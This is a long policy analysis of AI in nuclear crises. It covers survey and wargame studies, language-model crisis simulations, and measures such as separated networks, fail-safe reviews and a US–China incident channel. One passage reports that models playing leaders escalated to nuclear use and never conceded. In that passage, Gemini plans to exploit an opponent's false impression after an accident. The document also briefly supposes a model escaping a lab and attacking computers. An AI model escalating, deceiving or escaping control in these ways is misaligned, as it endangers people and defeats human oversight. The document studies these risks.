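Schelling suggested that an enemy might have less reason to test a threat if a machine would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. All respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still under Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

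In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a Russian AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and could support or oppose an attack regardless of their estimate. They also judged the risk of Russia using a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO held back. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automatic.

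| Respondents | Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Russia would launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points more likely | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | 13 points more likely |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | More likely | No clear difference | More likely |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No difference, at about 39% | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

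The second and third experiments used milder wording, leaving out the sentences on whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. There were too few members of parliament to split into groups, so each one read both versions of the threat.

Oddly, the politicians became less willing to defy a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. Politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so more careful, or they may have thought it easier to justify giving way to something so unusual. Because the politicians saw both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were comparing and answered accordingly, although earlier research suggests this is usually a small problem.

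In August 2026, the same researchers warned in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) that a state could use an automatic nuclear system to protect an invasion as well as to deter an attack on itself. They write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The first experiment found both effects, but neither of the others did. Schwartz and Horowitz are more cautious in their journal article, where they accept that the politicians' disbelief makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

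The automatic threat also may not have worked as Schelling had in mind, by making defiance look more dangerous than compliance. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Putin by 12 points and the perceived danger of a mistaken launch without any defiance by 13. Attacking Russian forces therefore looked no riskier relative to holding back than it had under a human threat. People may have wanted to give way because the whole situation frightened them more, or because they hoped Russia would then switch the system off.

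The experiments also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the system is on. Respondents in both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated group also read that the system was running. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken the effect. If the effect shrank in proportion to people's confidence that the system was on, those who put the chance at one in four would raise their estimate by about 3 points instead of 12. An adversary with only a public announcement to go on might well be that doubtful.

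### What cabinets do when their nuclear command may fail

Leaders might also automate because they fear losing control of their weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this fear using a much larger wargame, with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it 12 times, at sites including American military colleges, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

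The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They also randomly chose some teams to learn that the neighbour probably had the same weapon to use against them.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberweapon, and no weakness of its own | 41% | 21% |
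| A cyberweapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

Having only a weakness mostly made teams cautious. Some players doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work and did not want to start a war they could not fight. Many theorists would have expected these teams to be the most dangerous, since they had reason to fire before losing the ability to.

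Confidence in the cyberweapon was more dangerous. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 relied on the cyberweapon, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. The instructions described the cyberweapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. More than 30 per cent of the teams that had no such weapon still wrote one into their plans.

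This result is relevant to AI that can find nuclear forces, although the game included no such AI. A military that trusts its software for locating mobile launchers too much might behave like the teams that trusted their cyberweapon.

Weakness had a slower and more worrying effect. To ensure they could still retaliate, many of the vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders permission to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch. Several also meant this as a signal. One team told commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the country's nuclear command system, and decided to inform the neighbour. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

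In the imagined Baltic war, American planners unknowingly struck a relay station that served a nuclear regiment. If Russian commanders had been under the first of those orders, that one strike could have met the condition for nuclear retaliation.

Schneider and colleagues did not test whether a neighbour would believe such an announcement, because no live opponent responded to the teams' moves. They also deliberately made the cyberweapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If the teams were spread evenly over the four groups, each group had about 29, so 21 per cent means around six teams. The difference between teams with and without the cyberweapon is clear enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

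Later work has examined how the networks are built. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a few highly centralised command or data centres can give states a reason to escalate deliberately, while entanglement and complexity make inadvertent escalation more likely. Shared sensors and joint command software tend to have those features.

### Not knowing how much AI the rival uses

The 2023 crisis games at CSIS bear more directly on the problem of misreading. At first, players who knew how much AI their rival was using responded much like those who did not, but the two groups' responses diverged in the last of the three rounds.

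By then the rival had attacked the players' early-warning radars, intelligence satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave both sides a way out. Some said they were signaling to the rival's algorithms as well as to its leaders. Players who did not know about the AI hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a stronger blow would make up for what they did not understand.

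The groups also tended to prefer different targets. Those who knew about the AI talked about attacking the systems that support decisions, to slow the war down and give people time to think. Those who did not know preferred to destroy weapons, because they could be sure what a weapon did. That difference was not statistically significant, and the groups did not differ in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

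The games were small, and only one of the about six comparisons CSIS reports between the groups was significant. If knowing about the rival's AI made no difference, and each comparison had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26 per cent. The finding is plausible and fits the worry that people respond with more force to an opponent they cannot read, but it needs repeating with many more players.

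The rival also followed a script that made it escalate whatever the players did. Players either knew or did not know about its AI in general, but they did not have to work out whether a person or a machine had carried out a particular strike.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis, and found the models more aggressive and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

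In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 longer games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both players privately assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

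Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Threats of strategic nuclear attack rank above tactical use on Payne's scale, so these figures may include some games in which a model only made threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options to make concessions, even when it was losing.

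GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look cautious. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

The models' much higher rate of nuclear use does not by itself show that they are readier than people to use nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 9 per cent of human teams used them even in the more serious scenario, but each team made only one plan, while the models kept playing until somebody won or time ran out. If a human team had an independent 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, the chance that it would use them at least once in ten turns would be 61 per cent. People would probably not behave like that, since most of the teams wanted to avoid nuclear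 use altogether.

The most relevant part of Payne's design is its accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and revealed this only to that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Some models then chose to exploit the false impression this created. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use this to hold on to territory.

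In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the next turn, close to the deadline, it chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets in the disputed area. An accident turned this into all-out nuclear war. Gemini, playing the other side, had predicted a conventional attack and had no way to find out that GPT-5.2 had chosen a more limited attack than the one that occurred.

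These games show how particular models behave when researchers put them in charge, which no government is known to have done. They do not show how a human adversary would interpret a model's actions. They are more useful as a warning about decision-support systems. A model that never makes concessions when it plays a leader may also omit them from the options it gives a real leader, who may not notice the omission.

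### The studies compared

| Study | Who decided | Could the opponent see who or what was in control? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | People playing governments, with AI directing some Chinese moves | Unclear; players used autonomy settings as signals | Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to a missile attack on a fleet |
| Lin-Greenberg, 2022 | National security professionals | Not at issue; the drones had remote pilots | Retaliation for a crewed aircraft but no strikes for a drone |
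| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | Teams acting as cabinets | No live opponent | A cyberweapon encouraged attack; a weakness encouraged caution, but also automation |
| CSIS, 2023 | National security professionals against a scripted rival | Players knew how much AI the rival used in one group, not in the other | Not knowing led to harder conventional strikes late in the crisis |
| Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026 | Members of the public and of parliament | Yes; intelligence agencies had confirmed it | An automatic threat made people somewhat readier to give way, though not in every sample |
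| Payne, 2026 | Language models | No; the opponent could not recognise accidents | Frequent nuclear escalation, with one deliberate all-out war |

### The missing experiment

None of these studies keeps the attack the same and changes only what the victim knows about who carried it out. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could tell all participants that a conventional missile had destroyed one of their country's early-warning radars during a war with a nuclear rival. One group would learn that an enemy general had ordered the strike, another that an autonomous weapon had chosen the radar by itself, and a third that nobody knew who or what was responsible. Each group would then choose a response and say how likely they thought a nuclear attack was.

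A sceptic who thinks leaders respond to damage and interests would expect similar answers from all three groups. If people retaliated much less against the autonomous weapon, it would matter a good deal whether an adversary could tell the difference. The group that did not know who or what was responsible would be the most informative. If its answers matched those of people who blamed a general, that would suggest people assume intent when they lack evidence.

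A fourth group could hear the rival's government blame a malfunction, which would show how much that excuse sways them. Researchers could also vary how reliable participants think the rival's weapons are, to test whether people under pressure follow Bayes' rule.

The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support for retaliation from 50 to 40 per cent. A wargame with 29 teams in each group could reliably detect only a difference of more than 35 percentage points. A sensible plan would be to run a large survey first and then a smaller set of games, in which one team commands partly autonomous forces and the other sees only what those forces do. Unlike a survey, the games could show misunderstandings building up over several moves.

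The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* asks governments and other funders to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions. It mentions a recent Institute for Security and Technology exercise on AI in nuclear command systems, but notes that the exercise was not specifically an experiment.

Suitable players may be harder to find than money. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 71 per cent of participants were American, and CSIS wanted more players from other countries in future games. The answers of Chinese and Russian officers matter most to Washington, but no Western university is likely to recruit several hundred such officers.

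## Ways to keep conventional AI apart from nuclear command and to show who is in control

Governments can reduce some of these dangers by separating nuclear equipment from conventional equipment and tightening the checks inside their own forces. They can do this without knowing how Chinese or Russian officers would react to a machine's mistake, and mostly without a rival's agreement. Showing an adversary who is in control is harder, because nobody has found a way to prove it that works as well as counting missiles.

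### Separate satellites and networks

When one satellite both warns of nuclear attack and alerts defences to conventional missiles, the obvious remedy is to split the jobs between two satellites. An enemy in a conventional war could then blind the conventional satellite and leave nuclear warning intact, so American leaders would have less reason to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one. Data networks could be separated too. If a planning program has no connection to the nuclear network, its errors can't spread there, and hackers who break into the program can't use it to reach the nuclear network.

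The United States is already separating some of its nuclear and conventional communications. Its current protected satellites carry both, but the Space Force plans to replace them with a separate system for each. In July 2025 it gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for the first two nuclear satellites. For missile warning, the United States is instead turning to large numbers of smaller satellites in lower orbits, which will watch for both ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons. These will still serve both nuclear and conventional missions, but an enemy would have to destroy many of them to stop the United States from detecting launches, so losing one should be less alarming.

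Besides money, another obstacle is that the officers who would have to keep conventional and nuclear systems apart value the connections between them and hope AI will strengthen them. The Arms Control Association quotes a former Air Force nuclear official who said that nuclear operations need "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces". For example, a bomber on a nuclear mission may depend on tankers and escorts that also fly conventional missions. Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US nuclear forces, who in October 2024 listed "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" among the possible benefits of AI.

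Sharing may also deter attacks, because an enemy may spare a satellite that it knows warns of nuclear attack but shoot down one that serves only conventional forces. This is a serious objection to separation, but the deterrent effect would have to be very large to lower the risk of nuclear war. If an attack on a shared satellite is ten times as likely to lead to nuclear war as an attack on a conventional one, sharing reduces the overall risk only if it prevents more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise happen. The objection is stronger for a government that mainly wants to keep its conventional satellites working, since it could lose more of them under separation.

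Another drawback of a dedicated nuclear satellite is that an enemy that really was planning a nuclear first strike would know exactly which satellite to destroy. Separate hardware also does not keep intelligence reports separate, because conventional and nuclear officers will both want to read them, whichever network carries them.

### A person between warning and launch

The Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to separate their early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to transfer any warning from one to the other. It calls this step a firebreak, meaning a barrier that stops a mistake from spreading. The warning software could show an attack on a screen, but nothing would change in the launch system until an officer had read the warning and entered it there.

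This would stop a false alarm from starting launch preparations automatically, but an officer could still pass on a false alarm that looked real, as the training tape did in November 1979. It might use up one of the president's ten minutes, and an officer in a hurry could enter something wrongly. It would be a small change for the United States, because officers there already check warnings by voice. It matters more for systems that governments have yet to build, including China's system for launch on warning.

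The association also wants Congress and the executive branch to avoid adding unnecessary software functions when the United States replaces its old nuclear command systems. It wants the new systems to perform the same tasks as the old ones, keep their several layers of human oversight, and be more secure and reliable. Each new function can fail in ways nobody predicted, and AI makes such failures harder to trace. Contractors and commanders will find this advice hard to follow because new functions are a large part of the reason for buying a new system.

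### Lists of sites that software may not target

American planners already keep lists of places that their forces may not strike, or may strike only with special permission. A government could make a similar list of nuclear command sites and program its targeting software never to propose them as targets and its autonomous weapons not to attack them. The main problem is knowing which sites to list. In the Baltic example, a list would have protected the relay station only if someone on the American side had known about the buried cable.

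The owner knows about the cable and could hand over a list of its own. India and Pakistan have a limited arrangement of this kind. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. But the agreement covers sites such as reactors and fuel plants, which are hard to hide and have little use in a conventional battle. It doesn't cover command posts or air bases near them.

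A list of command sites would reveal much more. Suppose that 10 of the 200 air-defence sites in the Baltic example also serve nuclear forces. Without a list, a site picked at random would have a 5 per cent chance of being one of the ten. If Russia listed exactly those ten, NATO would know where to strike to cut off the nuclear forces. Russia could hide the ten among 40 ordinary sites, but one in five of the listed sites would still be nuclear, four times the share among all 200. NATO would also suspect Russia of using the list to protect its ordinary air defences. If NATO lost aircraft to batteries that it had promised not to attack, it would probably soon abandon the promise.

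A shorter list that covers only large early-warning radars could avoid most of these problems. These radars are few and visible in commercial satellite images, so a promise to keep weapons away from them would reveal almost nothing. The promise would not protect hidden relay stations, and a radar's owner might be tempted to put anti-aircraft missiles next to it. But these radars are among the sites whose loss would frighten a nuclear state most, and a government could keep its weapons away from them without waiting for an agreement.

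### Independent sources and tests of judgement

American warning officers check whether two kinds of sensor show the same event before they treat it as an attack. Conventional forces could adopt a similar rule for any action with possible nuclear consequences, and require a second source before they strike near a warning site or board a ship suspected of carrying nuclear cargo. A second look at the original intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in 2026, but only after aircraft had taken off.

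The two sources have to be independent, which is harder to arrange when the same software processes both. Suppose each source wrongly reports a missile launcher 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong together 0.25 per cent of the time. If half of each source's mistakes come from a shared recognition program, both will be wrong together about 2.6 per cent of the time, or about ten times as often. An officer would see two confirmations in either case. The rule also adds delay, and a mobile target may be gone before the second report arrives.

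Kimball's editorial calls for independent audits of how militaries use AI in nuclear operations, and for regular reports by their officers. Auditors could test whether people are really checking the AI's output by slipping ten false targets into an officer's ordinary work and counting how many the officer rejects. An officer who misses half of all errors would have about a one in 1,000 chance of catching all ten. Militaries would probably resist publishing the results, because an enemy could learn from a low score how easily its decoys would get through.

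### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of everything that could lead to the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a country's nuclear weapons. An American committee led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, conducted such a review in the early 1990s. The US Navy later fitted its missile submarines with locks that need a code from outside the submarine, so a crew could no longer launch missiles on its own.

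The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, wants all nine nuclear states to carry out such reviews and to include AI in them. Isabelle Williams makes the case in the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). Earlier reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that human judgement was central, and that engineers could test the technology adequately. Williams thinks all three assumptions may now be unsafe. She also points out that people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officers and officials don't understand advanced AI.

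Her proposal is useful because it covers nuclear "and related" systems, and Williams includes intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations among the places where AI could affect a nuclear decision. A review limited to launch procedures would miss a relay station that served both a missile regiment and air defence. A review that traced every communication line into and out of the regiment might find the station, and its owner could then lay a second cable. The second cable would make a mistaken strike less dangerous even if no enemy learned of the review.

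Reviews are also cheap compared with satellites, and a state can keep the findings secret. Both make reviews easier to accept, but secrecy limits how much they can reassure a rival, who learns at most that a review took place. The findings go out of date quickly, since developers may update an AI system many times between reviews.

On 9 and 10 November 2026, former American officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing for their third dialogue on fail-safe reviews. They worked on common principles for such reviews and compared views on the new risks from AI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Everyone took part in a personal capacity, so the talks committed neither government to anything.

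### Limits on delegation and on machines that lose contact

In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, teams that feared for their nuclear command system often let lower-level commanders launch, or planned to automate the launch. A government could decide in peacetime how far such permissions may go, who can cancel them and when they expire. It could set similar limits for conventional forces, for example by letting only the defence secretary approve a strike on a warning radar, or by returning a ship's guns to manual control when an attack is over.

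Such limits would make a frightened local commander less likely to start a nuclear war. But a state that expects an enemy to kill its leaders may think the limits make an attack more tempting. A permission that expires after 12 hours is also no use to a submarine that has been out of contact for a week. Kimball favours moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, a broader step that could reduce the risk of miscalculation.

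The Arms Control Association proposes a binding international rule that people must oversee autonomous conventional weapons at all times, and that any such weapon must switch itself off if it loses radio contact with its operators. It warns that without these safeguards, a faulty weapon might strike an enemy's nuclear command or retaliatory forces.

Engineers could build this rule into a weapon fairly easily, but many militaries would strongly oppose it, because a cheap jammer would defeat drones that had to shut down when they lost contact. Ukraine says that some of its drones in Operation Spider's Web did the opposite, switching to AI when the signal failed. A compromise would let a weapon that has lost contact continue only to a target that a person had already chosen, and make it turn back or crash harmlessly if it could not find that target. This would give up less military value, but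 the weapon would still strike if the person had chosen the wrong target.

Kimball also wants technical talks on "automated firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A simple version could lock any strike plan that included a listed site until a senior officer released it. A more ambitious version would have to identify automatically which actions might lead an enemy to use nuclear weapons. That requires judging what the enemy fears, which is probably what AI does worst.

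### Declarations, notice and visible crews

Internal checks reduce mistakes, but a rival can't see most of those checks. A government that wants to be understood could publish what its weapons are allowed to do on their own at sea, in the air, on land and in space. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement on keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, but no clear definition of which actions people must oversee. It suggests that nuclear states work out together which features of AI systems they find destabilising.

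Declaring when China's uncrewed patrol boats may fire without human approval could prevent the kind of mistake that the American captain made with them. If China said that the boats may fire on their own at any warship within 500 metres, the captain would be alarmed but would stay farther away. Admitting such exceptions to human control would also make China easier to believe if it later said that a boat had malfunctioned. But the declaration would show an enemy how to trigger the guns, and no one could check whether it was true.

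Governments could also give notice before they deploy autonomous weapons or use them in an exercise. The United States and the Soviet Union set a nuclear precedent in 1988, when they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned day, launch area and impact area. The recipient can compare the notice with what its sensors detect. If a government gave notice that 30 autonomous boats would be in a certain strait next Tuesday, other countries could easily check the number of boats, the place and the day, but not whether the boats were autonomous. Navies might give such notice in peacetime, but they would stop during a war, when they need surprise.

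Visible crewing means putting people where an adversary can see them. A navy might send a crewed ship with each group of uncrewed boats, so that a foreign captain knows whom to radio. This would help with local misunderstandings, but it would endanger sailors. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that a government is much more likely to retaliate when it loses people. An adversary who sees a crew on deck also can't tell whether the guns are set to fire automatically.

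### The US–China channel

The most prominent new measure is a channel for the United States and China to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. American officials proposed it in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). Trump and Xi approved it at the White House later that month.

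*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the result, which are nearly identical. The US government promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text has "AI" in place of "SI". Neither sentence makes clear whether the channel would cover military incidents.

Other evidence suggests that the two governments were thinking mainly of advanced AI models. Bessent, who is in charge of economic policy, said in New York on 10 November that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In the prepared remarks quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)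 reports that the warnings would concern serious incidents involving each side's models. A model that escaped from a laboratory and attacked foreign computers would clearly qualify. A drone that hit the wrong radar might also qualify, since its recognition program is a model, but officers would have to argue the point during the crisis. Public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

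At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists it separately from the AI channel, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says they would sign it "as soon as possible". A stray strike would more naturally be handled under the memorandum, but neither report connects the memorandum to AI. Neither channel might handle such an incident well, because the people who understand the software could be on one and those who command the drones on the other.

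Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. It has no verification or enforcement and does not limit what either country builds, which probably made it possible. Analysts interviewed for ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as an area of competition. But China has its own reasons to want military incidents covered. In its 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan also quotes, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation".

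A crisis line between governments helps only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Regular test calls about small incidents would be one way to form that habit. The institute is also developing a communications system called CATALINK that it hopes will keep working during a conflict. This would help if cables were broken, but not if a minister refused to answer.

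### The five nuclear powers and the Rome appeal

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have their own talks. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). These consultations began around 2010, are infrequent and have never involved heads of state. None of the five governments has published what they discussed.

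France chairs the group this year. In April its foreign minister announced an agenda that included "measures to reduce strategic risks", ending production of material for nuclear weapons, and bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force. AI was not on the agenda, though the measures on strategic risks could easily include it. The group would be the natural place to ask Russia to promise human control, since Russia has not done so. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside the group, and three of them have relatively small arsenals that better conventional AI might threaten sooner.

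Pressure has also come from outside government. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. According to Kimball, they urged governments to act immediately, with help from the companies that build the most advanced models, to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The appeal seems to have come out of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which met in mid-July at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. An OpenAI employee sat on one of its panels with nuclear specialists.

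The appeal matters mainly because of who supported it. Asking AI companies for help is sensible because they know how their models fail, and militaries often don't. But an appeal about nuclear operations doesn't obviously apply to the planning software at a conventional headquarters. Kimball wanted Trump and Xi to begin talks in September on reducing nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear systems. The two leaders instead agreed on the AI channel and the military memorandum.

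### Why missiles are easier to check than human control

Under New START, the expired US-Russian treaty, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Every missile had an identification number, and inspectors could choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it. Building a missile takes a long time, so a count stayed roughly right until the next visit.

An engineer can copy a program in seconds and replace it as soon as inspectors have left. Inspectors could record the program's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its file, which would change if anyone altered the file. A matching fingerprint on a later visit would show that the file was the same, but not that the drone uses it in combat or that no other version is stored at another base.

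Inspectors would also learn too much. To find out whether a weapon can fire without permission, they would need to examine its code and perhaps its radio links, which might also reveal which camouflage defeats its cameras and which frequencies to jam. Missile inspections expose some secrets too, but a cover over the warhead hides most of them. Nobody has yet designed an equivalent for a targeting program.

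Even a perfect inspection of the software would not show how carefully people review the targets it recommends. An inspector could watch an officer approve 80 targets in an hour and still not know whether the officer had thought about any of them, and the officer would surely be more careful while a foreigner was watching. Planting false targets to see whether the officer catches them would be a better test, but no military is likely to let a rival run one.

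Governments struggle to agree even about events that leave physical evidence. The United States accuses China of a small nuclear test in June 2020, and a senior American official argued in October 2026 that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system can't detect every violation, according to the Arms Control Association. Switching a drone from asking permission to firing at will would be harder to detect, because it doesn't shake the ground as a nuclear explosion does.

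### Rules for conduct that everyone can see

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two governments made rules about what ships and aircraft could do, rather than trying to establish each time whether a captain had acted on orders. Ships had to keep well clear of each other to avoid collisions. Crews could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, shine searchlights at its bridge, or launch objects towards it. Pilots could not practise attacks on ships or perform stunts over them. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, and meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

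The agreement needed no inspectors, because the crew of the other ship could see and photograph a violation. It also did not limit weapons, so neither navy had to give up anything it valued much. Most importantly for AI, a captain's motives did not affect whether the ship had broken the rules.

Similar rules could apply to autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove who controls them. An uncrewed boat would comply by staying two kilometres from foreign warships, and a drone by staying 100 kilometres from a warning radar, whether a person or a program is steering. A government that accepted responsibility for whatever its machines did would also gain less by blaming a malfunction. The United States and China could build on the rules they agreed on in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

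The comparison has limits. The 1972 rules were for navies at peace, and a rule against pointing guns means little once fighting starts. Captains also followed the rules themselves, understood each other's signals and had their own lives to protect. Engineers would have to program equivalent caution into an uncrewed boat, including what to do when a fishing boat blocks its way. Rules of this kind also regulate visible conduct, so they would not cover a program at a headquarters that puts the wrong site on a target list.

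### A stray strike on a radar

In another version of the Taiwan war, nobody orders an attack on the coastal radar. Jamming cuts off an American loitering munition from its operator, and the munition then detects the radar and dives into it. The radar also supplied data to China's missile-warning network, so Chinese leaders want to know whether a nuclear attack is coming.

| Measure | Would it have helped? |
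|---|---|
| Dedicated American nuclear satellites | No; the damage is to China's warning network |
| A Chinese radar used only for air defence | Yes; its loss would not have affected nuclear warning |
| A person between warning and launch in China | Somewhat; no automatic response, but the person may still fear an attack |
| A protected list stored in the munition | Yes, if the Americans knew about the radar's second role |
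| Switching off when contact is lost | Yes; the strike would not have happened |
| A required second source in Beijing | Yes; satellites that detect no missiles give leaders a reason to wait |
| A Chinese fail-safe review | Possibly; it might have led China to add a backup radar |
| An American declaration that people approve every strike | No; it would make the strike look deliberate |
| Visible crewing | No; the munition never has a crew |
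| A keep-out distance around warning radars | Possibly; the operator would have launched farther away, but the munition might still have drifted in |
| A hotline | Only with evidence that Beijing can check |

The United States would have had to take all the measures that could have prevented the strike, and China most of those that would have made it less frightening. Each government therefore depends partly on precautions that it can't take itself and can't see the other taking.

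A phone call alone would do little, because a government that had ordered the strike would also call it a malfunction. In the earlier calculation, that excuse lowered the chance of an ordered attack only from 51 to 46 per cent. But the Americans could also ground every munition of the same type for an hour and invite the Chinese to check that none were flying. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments would do this after a stray strike, but only 10 per cent after one they had ordered, since it would interrupt their own attack. Of the 100 ordered strikes in the earlier example, ten would be followed by a grounding, compared with about 88 of the 98 stray ones. Once Beijing saw the munitions stop, the chance that the strike was ordered would fall to about 10 per cent.

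In a worse crisis, where Chinese leaders had already put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent, the same signal would lower their estimate from 93 to 58 per cent, a big drop but not enough to reassure anyone. The grounding would also have a military drawback, because Chinese forces could use the hour to move.

Preventive measures make grounding the munitions a more valuable signal. If a switch-off rule and a protected list reduced stray strikes on the radar from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, Beijing would be 91 per cent sure that any strike that still occurred was deliberate. Grounding the munitions would lower that to 53 per cent. The two militaries would have to agree on the signal in peacetime, because a Chinese officer who had never heard of it might mistake the lull for a pause before a larger attack.
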